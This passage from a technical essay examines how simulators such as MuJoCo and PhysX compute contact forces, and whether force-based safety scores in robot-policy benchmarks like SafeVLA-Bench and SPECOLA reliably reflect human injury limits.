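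The reported force therefore depends on the length of the time step. An impulse of 1 N·s is reported as 500 N over a 2 ms step, 250 N over 4 ms and 100 N over 10 ms. Halving the time step to make a simulation more accurate doubles its peak forces. The impulse hardly changes, because it equals the momentum that the collision removes. For a 9 kg arm that comes to rest from 0.3 m/s, the impulse is 2.7 N·s at any step length.

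With rigid contact, a force cap acts as a speed limit that depends on the simulator's time step. For a Franka arm with an effective mass of 2.9 kg, a 200 N cap at a 2 ms step allows an impulse of 0.4 N·s, which the arm exceeds if it stops within one step from more than 0.14 m/s. At a 4 ms step, the speed limit rises to 0.28 m/s.

Friction also makes contact forces hard to compute. *Computation*, a chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, notes that rigid contact with friction is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Many popular engines therefore use approximations, which the chapter calls "poorly-documented shortcuts". MuJoCo's developers are describing their competitors, but they are right that an engine's approximations are hard to see from its output.

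### Forces that come from overlap

Because time advances in steps, simulated bodies often overlap slightly before the engine detects a contact. The engine then pushes them apart, and the speed at which it does so is another setting. Zhou and colleagues compared settings by placing a simulated can in a basket in 300 positions where the engine detected an overlap between the two. They estimated how long each engine took to remove the overlap by dividing the overlap by the speed at which the can left.

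| Engine and setting | Time to remove the overlap (ms) | Exit speed (m/s) | Positions in which the can was thrown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 2.6 | 8.77 | 91% |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 1.4 | 16.78 | 90% |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 16.5 | 1.36 | 65% |
| MuJoCo, default | 38.6 | 0.56 | 5% |
| MuJoCo, shorter time constant (8 ms) | 10.6 | 1.99 | 42% |

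The same scene produced exit speeds that differed by a factor of 30. Running PhysX with more iterations, which should bring it closer to its own ideal solution, almost doubled the exit speed.

Such forces can appear in a policy's score even when the policy did nothing wrong. In one RoboTwin rollout, a can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one step after the robot had placed it in a basket and let go. Zhou and colleagues traced these jumps to a numerical threshold in PhysX that made it report overlaps of about 2 cm between parts that were not touching. The can weighs only 10 g, so the false force was about 55 N. If PhysX removed a 2 cm overlap by moving a 500 g pot in one step, the force would be over 600 N.

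MuJoCo benchmarks have less of this problem. Zhou and colleagues found unexplained jumps in 2 of 400 LIBERO rollouts and 5 of 300 RoboCasa rollouts, none faster than 1.6 m/s. However, 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states place objects partly inside the floor or table, up to 38 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes them out before the policy acts, and a force log that begins too early would include the forces from this correction. Fan and colleagues found a force above 200 N in the first recorded frame of one LIBERO starting state, which was used in 12 of the 22,500 rollouts they checked. Few rollouts were affected, but anyone scoring force should leave out the period when the scene is settling.

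### MuJoCo's softened contact

MuJoCo does not treat contact as perfectly rigid. It lets bodies overlap a little and then removes the overlap as a damped spring would. The developers' reasons are that real materials also deform, and that the softened problem has a single best solution, which a computer can find quickly. For a single contact, MuJoCo's modelling guide gives the approximate equation

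$$a_1 + d\,(b v + k r) = (1-d)\,a_0$$

Here $a_0$ is the relative acceleration the two bodies would have without the contact, and $a_1$ is their relative acceleration with it. The distance between the surfaces is $r$, which is negative when they overlap, and $v$ is its rate of change. The virtual spring has stiffness $k$ and damping $b$. The *impedance* $d$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the contact can resist, with values near 1 for hard contacts.

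Users normally set $k$ and $b$ indirectly, through a *time constant* $T$ and a damping ratio. The time constant is roughly the target time for removing an overlap, and its default is 20 ms. The default damping ratio of 1 makes the overlap shrink without oscillating. The impedance rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first millimetre of overlap.

If the motors are not pushing and the impedance has reached its final value, these settings give a contact force of

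$$F \approx \mu\left(\frac{2u}{T} + \frac{x}{T^2}\right)$$

where $u$ is the speed at which the bodies approach each other, $x$ is the depth of the overlap and $\mu$ is their reduced mass. At first touch the overlap is zero and the speed is greatest, so the force jumps straight to about $2\mu u/T$ and then declines. In the collision model behind the standard's speed limits, by contrast, the force starts at zero and peaks when the tissue is most compressed.

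Suppose a 9 kg arm hits a fixed counter at 0.3 m/s. With MuJoCo's default contact settings, the force starts at about 270 N, halves within 9 ms and reaches zero after about 40 ms. The user can make the contact harder by shortening the time constant, but MuJoCo normally keeps it at two physics steps or more for stability. LIBERO's steps are 2 ms long, so its minimum is 4 ms. At that setting, the starting force $2\mu u/T$ equals $\mu u$ divided by the step length, which is the force a rigid engine would report.

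| How the arm is stopped | Peak force (N) | Duration (ms) | Impulse (N·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid contact, 2 ms step | 1,350 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Rigid contact, 4 ms step | 675 | 4 | 2.7 |
| MuJoCo, 4 ms time constant | 1,350 | 2–8 | about 3 |
| MuJoCo, default 20 ms time constant | 270 | 40 | about 3 |
| Ideal spring as stiff as a trapped hand | 246 | 34 | 5.4 |

The peak force varies more than fivefold, while the impulse varies by a factor of two at most. The difference in impulse comes from rebound, since an arm that bounces back at full speed receives twice the impulse of one that stops without rebounding.

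MuJoCo's default contact settings give nearly the same peak force as a trapped hand, but only because this arm weighs 9 kg. Doubling the effective mass doubles the peak force in MuJoCo but raises it by only 41% on a real spring. The two peaks are equal at an effective mass of 7.5 kg. Below that, the simulated peak is lower than the peak on a hand would be.

This happens because the time constant sets how quickly an overlap disappears, not how stiff the surface is in newtons per millimetre. The stiffness therefore depends on the masses involved. With the default settings, the contact between the counter and the 9 kg arm has a stiffness of 22.5 N/mm, less than a third of a hand's. For a loose 200 g cup on the same counter, the stiffness is only 0.5 N/mm, so the simulated contact between ceramic and stone is far softer than flesh.

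This choice is common because it keeps simulations stable when objects differ greatly in weight. The Genesis engine follows MuJoCo's convention, and Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* explains that this convention scales stiffness so that light and heavy bodies respond consistently. Rapier's *integration parameters* describe contact softness as a frequency and a damping ratio, so that it does not depend on the masses. Users of the Newton engine can enter a material's stiffness and damping, but Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page explains that the software converts them to a time constant and a damping ratio before passing them to MuJoCo. If either value is zero or negative, Newton uses MuJoCo's defaults, so a researcher who sets the stiffness but leaves the damping at zero gets the default time constant of 20 ms.

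MuJoCo also accepts stiffness and damping directly, and the guide recommends this format for fitting a model to measurements, but these values are still relative to mass. To imitate a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm under a 9 kg arm, the stiffness setting would have to be about 8,300 per second squared if the hand is trapped. If the hand can move away, the reduced mass is only 0.56 kg, and the setting would have to be about 133,000 per second squared. No single setting represents the hand in both situations, or under the same arm in every posture.

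The settings can also differ between objects. When two objects touch, MuJoCo normally averages their settings, unless the scene's designer has given one priority. The peak force of a bowl on a counter depends on choices made for both the bowl and the counter, perhaps by different people. A force score is hard to interpret unless it is published with these settings and the time step.

### Contact points and pressure patches

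MuJoCo represents each contact as a point with a direction. A point has no area, so the engine can report a force but no pressure. Checking against the standard's pressure limits therefore requires assuming a contact area.

Point contacts also complicate the force reading. A flat-bottomed pan may touch the counter at four points, each carrying part of the load. If the robot presses down with 400 N, the log may contain four forces of 100 N. A program that takes the largest of them would put the pan under a 200 N cap, so it must first add the forces between each pair of bodies. Zhou and colleagues' software merges contacts in this way. Fan and colleagues' formula takes the largest force over all contacts, which would understate a spread-out load unless their software adds the forces at those points first.

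Friction has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Fan and colleagues use the magnitude of the total contact force, including the sideways part, but the standard's measuring instrument registers only the force along its spring. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the simulator's reading for a sliding contact would be up to 12% higher than the instrument's.

A few engines can model a contact patch. In a *pressure field* model, also called hydroelastic contact, each body has an imaginary internal pressure that is zero at its surface and rises with depth. Where two bodies overlap, the engine finds the surface on which their pressures are equal and treats it as the contact patch. The engine then adds up the pressure over the patch to get the total force. Elandt and colleagues introduced this method in a 2019 paper. Genesis lists a stiffness setting for it next to the one for point contact.

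Unlike point contact, a patch model can distinguish an edge from a flat plate. But its pressures are only as realistic as the stiffness the user enters. Elandt and colleagues also developed the method to approximate the total force between nearly rigid objects, not the pressure at each spot. Checking the pressures against human data would be difficult too, because the two laboratories that measured painful pressure on volunteers disagreed by a factor of almost three.

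### One reading every 50 milliseconds

A simulator's log can miss short impacts, as a real arm's can. When a 9 kg arm hits a free hand, the contact force lasts about 9 ms. A log that takes an instantaneous force reading every 50 ms therefore registers about one in six of these impacts, and records a force within 10% of the peak in only about one in 20 of all such impacts.

An impact on the chest lasts about 54 ms, so at least one reading always falls within it. In the worst case, though, one reading comes just after the impact starts and the next just before it ends, and both are about 12% of the peak force. On average, the highest reading is about two-thirds of the peak.

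MuJoCo's default contact is especially easy to misread because its force is highest at the start. In the example of the 9 kg arm and the counter, the contact lasts 40 ms, but the force is above 200 N for only about 4 ms. A log that stores the force at the end of each control step would show some force four times out of five, but it would miss the force above 200 N about 92% of the time.

Recording the highest force across all 25 physics steps would avoid this problem. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026), a tool that checks rollouts against formal requirements, takes one observation after each action. In its LIBERO example, the program reads the scene after the simulator has finished all the physics steps for that action, so the observation reflects only the last step. Its RoboCasa adapter uses the same loop. Fan and colleagues store forces 20 times a second for both benchmarks. They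 take the maximum over contact pairs, but do not specify whether they also take it over the physics steps in between.

This matters because forces in LIBERO typically exceeded the limit for only a single reading. Fan and colleagues tested a stricter definition, under which a force counts as a violation only if it stays above 200 N for at least two readings in a row. This removed 64% of the force violations in LIBERO and 30% in RoboCasa, where the longest stretch above the limit was typically four readings.

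If the log keeps the maximum from each control step, the single readings are a fair count of short impacts. If it keeps only the last physics step, they are a small sample, and the log missed many other impacts. If a typical exceedance lasted 10 ms, for instance, the log would have recorded one in five. The two-reading rule would then work poorly, because it removes the few short impacts that the log did record. The rule is better suited to separating impacts from sustained presses than to filtering out errors.

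Mensah and Kress-Gazit separate the two more directly. On a LIBERO task in which the robot turns on a stove, they required the force on the robot to stay below 280 N and any force above 140 N to fall back below that level within half a second. Together, two policies broke this rule in 27 successful rollouts. In 23 of them, a finger kept pressing the stove's button, and in the other four the force rose above 280 N for a single reading. The count of long presses is probably sound, because each covers about ten readings or more, but there may have been more spikes than the four recorded.

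Frequent logging need not take much computation if the software keeps only a running maximum of the contact forces. Extracting the full state of the scene would take much more. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool needs 3.3 ms to do this, so running it at all 25 physics steps would add about 80 ms to each action, several times as long as the simulation itself takes. Researchers can also recover missing readings afterwards by replaying the rollout. The software by Zhou and colleagues records the motor commands at every physics step and can replay a LIBERO or RoboCasa rollout exactly, with the impulse and overlap of each contact.

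The same software can replay a rollout with the same motor commands but one setting changed, such as MuJoCo's time constant. This would be a good test of any force score. If reducing the time constant from 20 to 10 ms changes the ranking of policies, the ranking depends on the engine as well as on the policies.

### Simulated impacts against real ones

Studies that compare simulators with real impacts have mostly measured motion. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) recorded a cube tossed onto a table and a two-legged robot, Cassie, landing from a jump. They then fitted the contact settings of three simulation engines, MuJoCo, Drake and Bullet, to the recordings and checked how well each engine could reproduce the movement.

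The engines reproduced impacts in which the cube did not bounce surprisingly well, but they generally failed to reproduce elasticity. They also reproduced Cassie's overall motion well, though differences between the real robot and its model limited their accuracy. The engines' settings had been fitted, so an engine with default settings may do worse.

The cube result supports using impulse, as long as the engine models the bounce correctly. An engine that predicts the right speed after an impact must also have the right total impulse, because impulse is the change in momentum. If it gets the bounce wrong, the impulse can be off by up to a factor of two. In both cases, the result tells us little about peak force, because a short, hard push and a long, gentle one can leave the cube with the same speed.

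*Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a later study, has the same limitation. It tests a simulated rule that predicts a robot's speed after an impact from its speed before. On real hardware, the impact makes the robot vibrate, and contacts that should be simultaneous happen slightly apart. The robot's controller also reacts during the impact, so the measured speed does not reflect the collision alone. The study therefore has the robot follow a motion based on the predicted speeds and measures how much the controller has to correct it. A small correction means the prediction was good. This is a sensible test for planning a robot's movements, but it does not produce an error in newtons.

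Other comparisons lead to a similar conclusion. Zhou and colleagues cite Erez and colleagues (2015), in which engines disagreed on identical scenes, and Le Lidec and colleagues (2023), who show that contact models give up some physical consistency to make the calculation manageable. A force from one engine therefore cannot be compared directly with a force from another, although the differences don't show which engine is right.

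LIBERO simulates the same type of Franka arm that Kirschner and colleagues drove into an artificial trapped hand at 0.40 m/s, so simulated and measured forces can be roughly compared. The measured peaks were 289 and 228 N. At the same speed, with the arm's effective mass of 2.9 kg and ignoring any push from the motors, MuJoCo would report a peak of about 116 N with its default time constant and about 580 N with the shortest one that LIBERO's time step allows. The simulated peak could therefore be about half the measured force or about twice the measured force.

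A time constant of 8 to 10 ms would match these measurements, but it is fitted to one arm and one device and would give wrong results for an arm with a different mass. Svarny and colleagues' measurements across the workspace would allow a more thorough test.

Simulated contact forces can be too low or too high. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator smooths out brief peaks, which would make the reported force too low. In the Franka example, the default settings also give forces that are too low, but a short time constant gives forces that are too high. A researcher therefore cannot correct for the error by assuming that the real force was always greater.

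### What to trust in a force log

The most reliable information in the log is whether the robot touched something, provided the software checks every physics step. This result still depends on the simulated shapes, because engines usually build an object from simple convex pieces, which can fill in part of a hollow or thicken a handle. Collision detection can also fail, as PhysX's false overlaps show. In MuJoCo, such failures seem rare enough not to distort a comparison between policies.

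Sustained force is also fairly reliable. When an arm presses on a counter without moving, the counter must push back exactly as hard as the arm pushes. The contact settings change only how far the two bodies overlap, not the force. For a 9 kg arm pressing with 140 N, MuJoCo's formula gives an overlap of about 0.3 mm at the default time constant, and a shorter time constant reduces it.

The force depends on the simulated controller. Many controllers act like a spring between the gripper's actual and commanded positions. If that spring has a stiffness of 2 N/mm and the policy commands a position 100 mm below the counter's surface, the arm presses with 200 N. A real arm with a softer controller would press less hard with the same policy. The motors' strength also limits the force, and no joint torque reached 87 N·m in Fan and colleagues' rollouts. At a horizontal distance of 0.6 m from the shoulder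 joint, that torque corresponds to a downward force of about 145 N, so a much larger sustained reading at that distance would be worth checking. An almost straight arm can press harder along its own length.

A sustained force between several objects is less certain. If a robot pushes a rigid box into a slightly too narrow gap, the engine's overlap settings, rather than the robot's push, may largely determine how hard the walls squeeze the box. A score should therefore treat wedged objects separately.

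Impulse depends little on the time step and can be checked against the arm's mass and speed, but it is uncertain by up to a factor of two because physics engines do not reproduce bounce well. The standard has no limit for impulse, so to use it, researchers have to convert it into a force on a person, which requires knowing the stiffness of the body part.

Peak force, the quantity that a single cap in newtons limits, is the least reliable of these. It can still help compare policies if they all run in the same engine with the same arm, objects, time step and contact settings, and if the log keeps the maximum from every physics step. A higher peak then usually means that the arm hit something faster or with a greater effective mass, but its value in newtons is not a reliable estimate of the force on a person's body.

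### A counter is not a hand

Better logging and contact settings would make the force on the counter more realistic, but would not give the force on a hand. A hand compresses by almost 2 mm under 140 N, which spreads the load over a larger area. MuJoCo models every object as regaining its shape before the next contact, so earlier deformation does not affect later contacts. Flesh recovers more slowly, so a second push on the same spot may meet a different resistance.

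Simulating the standard's measuring instrument could reduce this gap. A researcher could replay a rollout, place a virtual plate on a 75 N/mm spring where the robot hit the counter, and read the force from the spring's compression. The spring would then set the stiffness, which would no longer change with the arm's mass. The simulation would need a heavy enough plate or a short enough time step to keep such a stiff spring stable. Fixing the spring's base in place would represent a trapped hand, and mounting it on a sliding 0.6 kg block would represent a free hand.

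## Turning a limit into a score

To turn a force log and a limit in newtons into a score, the scorer has to choose which bodies' contacts count, which number to use as the limit, how long a contact may last, and how to express the amount by which a force exceeds the limit. The scorer also has to decide whether to excuse contact that is part of the task.

Research groups have made these choices differently. Fan and colleagues cap the highest force in any contact at 200 N. Mensah and Kress-Gazit check each contact between the robot and another body, first against 140 N and then against a rule that tolerates short peaks. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026), a paper on making VLAs press more softly, uses a simulated wrist sensor and fails a rollout once the force has exceeded 30 N three times in a row. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024), a benchmark of household tasks, adds up the robot's collision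 forces over the rollout and caps the total. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the measured force from an allowed force and also penalises a policy for coming close to the limit.

Suppose a robot's finger presses a button with 210 N of force for 100 ms, and every log contains one reading per 50 ms.

| Scoring rule | Force and limit | Result for two readings of 210 N |
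|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA-Bench | Highest force in any contact, 200 N | Violation |
| SPECOLA, first rule | Force in each robot contact, 140 N | Violation |
| SPECOLA, second rule | The same force, 280 N for peaks and 140 N beyond half a second | Pass |
| CompliantVLA-adaptor | Wrist force, 30 N for three readings in a row | Pass |
| ManiSkill-HAB | Sum of all readings, 5,000 to 10,000 N | Pass, with 420 N added to the total |
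| ForesightSafety-VLA | Allowed force minus measured force | Unknown, because the paper gives no limit in newtons |

The rule with the lowest limit passes this press because it ignores anything shorter than three readings. How strict a score is therefore depends on the rest of the rule as well as the limit in newtons.

### A verdict with a margin

SafeVLA-Bench and SPECOLA both write their rules in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time. An STL formula gives both a pass-or-fail verdict and a *margin*, the amount by which the signal meets or breaks the requirement.

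The requirement that the force $f$ stay below 200 N has a margin of $200 - f(t)$ at time $t$. If two requirements must both hold, their joint margin is the smaller of the two margins, and if either is enough, it is the larger. If a requirement must always hold, its margin is the smallest value over the period, and if it must have held at least once, its margin is the largest.

Take five force readings, 50 ms apart: 0, 120, 230, 150 and 60 N. Under the rule "always below 200 N", the margin is

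$$\min(200,\ 80,\ -30,\ 50,\ 140) = -30 \text{ N}$$

so the rollout breaks the rule by 30 N. SPECOLA's second rule requires the force to stay below 280 N and to have been below 140 N at least once in the past half second:

$$\rho = \min_t\ \min\Big(280 - f(t),\ \max_{t-0.5\,\mathrm{s}\,\le\, t'\,\le\, t}\big(140 - f(t')\big)\Big)$$

The reading of 230 N gives the first part a margin of 50 N. The second part has a margin of 140 N because the initial reading of zero is still within the past half second. The same rollout therefore passes by 50 N.

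A margin measures how far the force is from the limit, but not how long a violation lasts. Under SPECOLA's second rule, a steady press at 150 N has a margin of −10 N whether it lasts 0.6 seconds or ten. If the force swings between 150 and 270 N, the margin is still −10 N, because it depends on the lowest force in each half second.

### How SafeVLA-Bench reports violations

Fan and colleagues tested 24 policies, 18 on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa365, with three tested on both. They ran each LIBERO policy 200 times in each of four suites and each RoboCasa365 policy 50 times on each of 18 tasks, for 22,500 rollouts in total.

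A rollout counts as safe if it breaks none of the rules that apply to its task. The *unsafe-success rate* is the share of all rollouts that reach the goal but break a rule. A policy that seldom succeeds can have a low rate even if many of its successes are unsafe. On RoboCasa365, the policy $\pi_0$ has the lowest rate, 12.3%, but it succeeded in only 32.4% of rollouts, and 38% of those successes were unsafe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has the highest rate, 37.7%, but it succeeded in 81.9% of rollouts, and 46% of those successes were unsafe. The two policies are therefore closer when compared by the share of their successes that were unsafe.

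Counting only successes also leaves out much of the rough behaviour. Across both benchmarks, 58% of failed rollouts broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones.

Neither rate distinguishes a contact of 201 N from one of 500 N. For this, SafeVLA-Bench has a *severity index*. For a peak force $F$ above the 200 N cap, the depth of the violation is

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{F - 200}{400 - 200}\right)$$

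A peak force of 201 N scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5, and 400 N or more scores 1. Each rollout's score is the depth of its worst violation of any rule. The index is the average score over all rollouts, with safe ones counted as zero.

On the common scale, a 300 N contact, a cup tilted by 22.5 degrees and a neighbouring object pushed 7.5 mm all score 0.5. Fan and colleagues say that equal scores do not mean equal harm, which makes their average hard to interpret. They also find that frequency and severity can rank policies differently. $\pi_0$, which had the fewest unsafe successes on RoboCasa365, had the worst severity index of the nine policies (0.318).

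On LIBERO, unsafe successes make up 17.9% of rollouts on average, and those with a depth of 1, the maximum, make up 7.1%. About 40% of unsafe successes therefore get the same score, even though some violations may be far worse than others. In some of these, the arm touched itself, which always scores 1. The ceiling is also useful for force, because simulated peaks are unreliable and a single false spike of several thousand newtons could otherwise dominate a policy's average.

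### The force rules on their own

Three of the eight rules cap force at 200 N. One applies to the arm or gripper pressing against furniture, another to a held object pressing against furniture, and the third to the highest force in any contact. Only the third can be checked from LIBERO's logs.

The highest force exceeded 200 N in 12.2% of LIBERO rollouts and 40.3% of RoboCasa365 rollouts. The fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90% each exceeded 200 N in 9.5–14.3% of rollouts, based on averaging the published rates over the four suites. That is about half of the 18–28% of rollouts that broke any rule.

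The task matters more than the policy. The table gives the share of rollouts above 200 N in each LIBERO suite.

| LIBERO suite | Average of 18 policies | Lowest policy | Highest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (same task, different layouts) | 1.8% | 0% | 6% |
| Object (different objects) | 3.9% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Goal (different goals) | 20.9% | 15% | 30.5% |
| LIBERO-10 (ten longer tasks) | 22.3% | 13% | 51.5% |

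Ranking the policies by force alone also changes their order. VLA-Adapter is the safest on LIBERO when all the rules count, but it exceeded the force cap in 11.5% of rollouts, which ties it with another policy for ninth place. Cosmos-Policy-2B is fourteenth of 18 overall because it often pushes neighbouring objects, yet it exceeded the cap in only 9.5% of rollouts, the second-lowest rate. OpenVLA-7B has the lowest rate, 8.9%, but it also has the lowest success rate, and it may have exceeded the cap less often partly because some rollouts failed before they reached the forceful part of the task. With 800 rollouts per policy, each of these rates is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so the order in the middle of the table means little.

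On RoboCasa365, the more successful policy did not make gentler contact. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 (81.9% against 43.1%), but their force rates were nearly the same, at 38.2% and 37.2%.

These rates depend heavily on which contacts are counted. About 3,260 RoboCasa365 rollouts exceeded the general cap. The rule for the arm against furniture accounts for at most 1,760 of them, and the rule for held objects for fewer than 30. In the remaining 45%, the force came from contacts that neither rule counted. The gripper may have squeezed an object, two objects may have collided, or the robot may have pulled on a door it was supposed to open. A score that counted only the arm's unplanned contact with furniture would be about half as high.

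Mensah and Kress-Gazit leave out contacts between two objects, which is sensible if the concern is what the robot might do to someone. Their 140 N limit applies separately to each pair of bodies, so if two fingers each press on the same object with 130 N, both contacts pass, although the object receives 260 N. The standard limits the total force on a body region, so a score that uses its numbers should add these forces as vectors.

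### Raising and lowering the cap

Fan and colleagues rescored the same rollouts with a different force cap and left all the other rules unchanged.

| Force cap | LIBERO: safe rollouts | LIBERO: successes that were unsafe | RoboCasa365: safe rollouts | RoboCasa365: successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 37.2% | 26.3% | 71.1% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 19.6% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
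| 500 N | 87.0% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 25.5% |

In 27.7% of RoboCasa365 rollouts, the only fault was a force between 200 and 500 N. The standard's limits run from 65 N for the face to 440 N for a knock on the thigh, so choosing a different body part could move the cap across most of the range in the table. Depending on that choice, the share of RoboCasa365 rollouts counted as safe might be a quarter or three-quarters.

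Changing the cap changes the order of the policies, which makes a poor choice of cap matter more. Fan and colleagues measure this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the ranking by safe rollouts, $\tau$ averages 0.55 when the cap falls to 100 N and 0.68 when it rises to 500 N. Leaving ties aside, about 22% of policy pairs swap places at 100 N and about 16% at 500 N. The safest policy changes in two of the five suites at 100 N and in all five at 500 N, though a new tie for first place counts as a change.

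Fan and colleagues conclude that rankings stay similar under moderate changes in the thresholds, with an average $\tau$ of 0.84 across their three safety measures. That average covers six changes, only two of which involve force. One of the others doubles the limit on joint torque, which no rollout came near, so its rankings agree perfectly. They acknowledge this and give a lower average, 0.75, for the cases in which at least one score changed. Taken separately, the results for the two force caps show that the ranking depends considerably on the cap.

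### Brief peaks and long presses

The standard allows twice as much force in a brief knock as in sustained pressing, so a score based on its limits needs a rule about how long contact lasts. Fan and colleagues counted a violation only when two consecutive readings exceeded the limit. This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa365, leaving roughly 4% and 28% of rollouts in violation. The share of unsafe rollouts among the fifteen most successful LIBERO policies fell from 18–28% to 10–22%. The best policy stayed the same in only seven of 15 combinations of suite and measure.

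Unlike the standard, this rule puts no limit on a peak that lasts a single reading, so a blow of 2,000 N would pass.

SPECOLA's second rule is closer to the standard because it keeps an upper limit for short peaks. Mensah and Kress-Gazit tested both rules on the LIBERO stove task, giving each policy 50 attempts. OpenVLA-OFT completed 49 and $\pi_{0.5}$ completed all 50. Nearly all of these successes broke the simple 140 N limit, which is the standard's limit for pressing on a hand or a chest. Each time, the robot exceeded the limit while pressing the stove's button with a finger.

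| Successful rollouts | OpenVLA-OFT (49) | $\pi_{0.5}$ (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Force exceeded 140 N | 42 | 47 |
| Broke the second rule | 15 | 12 |
| of which long presses | 14 | 9 |
| of which only a peak above 280 N | 1 | 3 |

The choice of rule reverses the order of the two policies. OpenVLA-OFT looks gentler under the first rule, with violations in 86% of its successes against 94% for the other policy, but rougher under the second (31% against 24%). With about 50 rollouts per policy, both differences are too small to be sure of. Still, most of the contacts that violated the first rule were brief, and the standard would allow them on a hand that is free to move.

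The second rule has a loophole because any reading below 140 N restarts its timer. Suppose the finger presses with 270 N for nine readings, eases off to 130 N for one, and repeats this pattern for ten seconds. The average force is 256 N, far above the limit for pressing on a hand. But every half second includes a reading below 140 N, and no reading reaches 280 N, so the rollout passes with a margin of 10 N.

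Such contact occurred on real hardware in experiments by Svarny and colleagues, where a KUKA arm stayed against the measuring device and oscillated. COVR's protocol for real robots avoids the loophole because its timer starts at first contact and does not restart when the force dips.

A scorer can do something similar in STL by allowing a force above 140 N only if the robot was out of contact at some moment in the past half second:

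$$(f < 280)\ \wedge\ \Big(f < 140\ \vee\ \text{once}_{[0,\,0.5\,\mathrm{s}]}\,(f < 1)\Big)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and a force below 1 N counts as no contact. The chattering press breaks this rule soon after the first half second, with a margin of −129 N.

Even the revised rule would pass a finger that hits the button repeatedly, lifting off completely between hits, since each hit counts as a new impact. To catch this, the scorer could limit the total time above 140 N to, for example, half a second in any two seconds. The STL operators in SPECOLA do not add up time, but a program could compute the running total as an extra signal and limit it.

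### Contact that the task requires

A robot can't turn on a stove without touching it. To avoid penalising such necessary behaviour, Fan and colleagues label each task with what it involves and switch off the rules that conflict with the task. For example, they switch off the rule against tilting when the robot has to insert a wine bottle into a rack, and the rule on force between the arm and furniture when it has to open a drawer.

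For force, this exemption has almost no effect, because the general cap on the highest contact force is also 200 N and applies to all 22,500 rollouts. A robot that pulls a drawer handle with 250 N no longer breaks the furniture rule, but it still breaks the general one, so the rollout is still unsafe.

Some tasks therefore produce violations whichever policy performs them. Fan and colleagues found that in four of 58 tasks, every policy broke a rule in more than half of its successes. One of the four is turning on the stove in LIBERO-Goal, where the lowest share for any policy was 89.5%. The only rules that apply to this task concern force, joint torque and the arm touching itself. No rollout broke the torque rule, and successful rollouts in that suite rarely involved self-contact, so nearly all of these violations must come from force. This task probably accounts for at least 8 of the 20.9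 percentage points in the suite's average rate of force violations.

Fan and colleagues leave open whether such a task requires the contact or whether the rule should be relaxed. The stove results suggest the task requires contact but not that much force. In Mensah and Kress-Gazit's test, seven successes by OpenVLA-OFT and three by $\pi_{0.5}$ stayed within 140 N, and a real stove button needs only a few newtons. If the score excused all contact with the button, it would not show when a policy pushes far harder than it needs to.

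It is better to give required contact its own limit and report it separately from accidental contact. The distinction also matters for human safety, because a policy that hits a cupboard by accident has misjudged where something is and could misjudge the position of a forearm in the same way, while a policy that pushes a button too hard has at least found the button.

### Running totals and warning zones

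Shukla and colleagues cap the total force at 5,000 N for picking up an object, 7,500 N for placing one and 10,000 N for opening or closing a drawer or fridge. These caps are much larger than the standard's limits because they apply to the sum of the force readings over a rollout of up to 200 control steps, at 20 steps a second. A total of 5,000 N could come from an average of 25 N over all 200 steps, from 200 N held for 1.25 seconds, or from a single reading of 5,000 N. The total also depends on how often the software reads the force, since doubling the number of readings of the same press doubles the total.

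In this benchmark, a rollout that exceeds the cap counts as a failure, so rough handling lowers the success rate. One task was to pick up a cracker box while preparing groceries. In the training scenes, a policy trained on all the objects failed through excessive collisions in 61% of rollouts, and one trained only on that box failed this way in 25%. Counting these rollouts as failures prevents a policy from topping the ranking by being fast and violent. But the success rate alone does not distinguish policies that use too much force from those that fail for other reasons.

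Shukla and colleagues also tried limiting the total to 1,400 N, a figure they attribute to industry safety standards, and success fell by 5–20%, depending on the task. This total happens to equal ten readings of 140 N, or half a second at 140 N, which is the limit for pressing on a hand. A rollout whose only contact was a single reading of 1,400 N would also pass, even though that is five times the limit for a knock on the hand. Fan and colleagues chose not to adopt these totals because a sum and a peak are different quantities.

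Lyu and colleagues add a warning zone below the limit. Their score at each step is $q = F_{\text{allowed}} - F$, and a penalty accumulates whenever $q$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$. If the allowed force were 140 N and $\epsilon$ were 20 N, a policy would be penalized above 120 N. They also count the time a policy spends in the warning zone or above the limit. This distinguishes a policy that stays near 135 N from one that never exceeds 50 N, although neither breaks the limit.

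In the paper's force and torque scenarios, OpenVLA-OFT completed 46% of rollouts safely, with an average cost of 0.17. ACT, an imitation-learning policy, completed 22% safely, with an average cost of 0.40. These figures can be used to compare the two policies, but the paper does not give the allowed force, the width of the warning zone or the exact cost function. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the limit was closer to 20 N or 500 N, or relate the scores to the standard.

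### A human limit in an empty kitchen

The main objection to SafeVLA-Bench's force score is that its scenes contain no person and that 200 N is not the standard's force limit for any body region, either for pressing or for a knock. Hartmann and colleagues note that the standard's 2025 edition defines both kinds of contact and uses them in risk assessment, so a single cap drops a distinction basic to the standard.

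The cap also leaves out pressure. *GentleHumanoid* (2025), a paper on a humanoid robot that hugs and supports people, includes pressure by assuming a very small contact area. The paper spreads a 15 N force over 0.25 cm² and gets 60 N/cm², half the standard's lowest limit for the chest. The same calculation for 200 N gives 800 N/cm², above every pressure limit in the standard. A 200 N force would need a contact area of at least 1.7 cm² to stay within the chest's limit for pressing.

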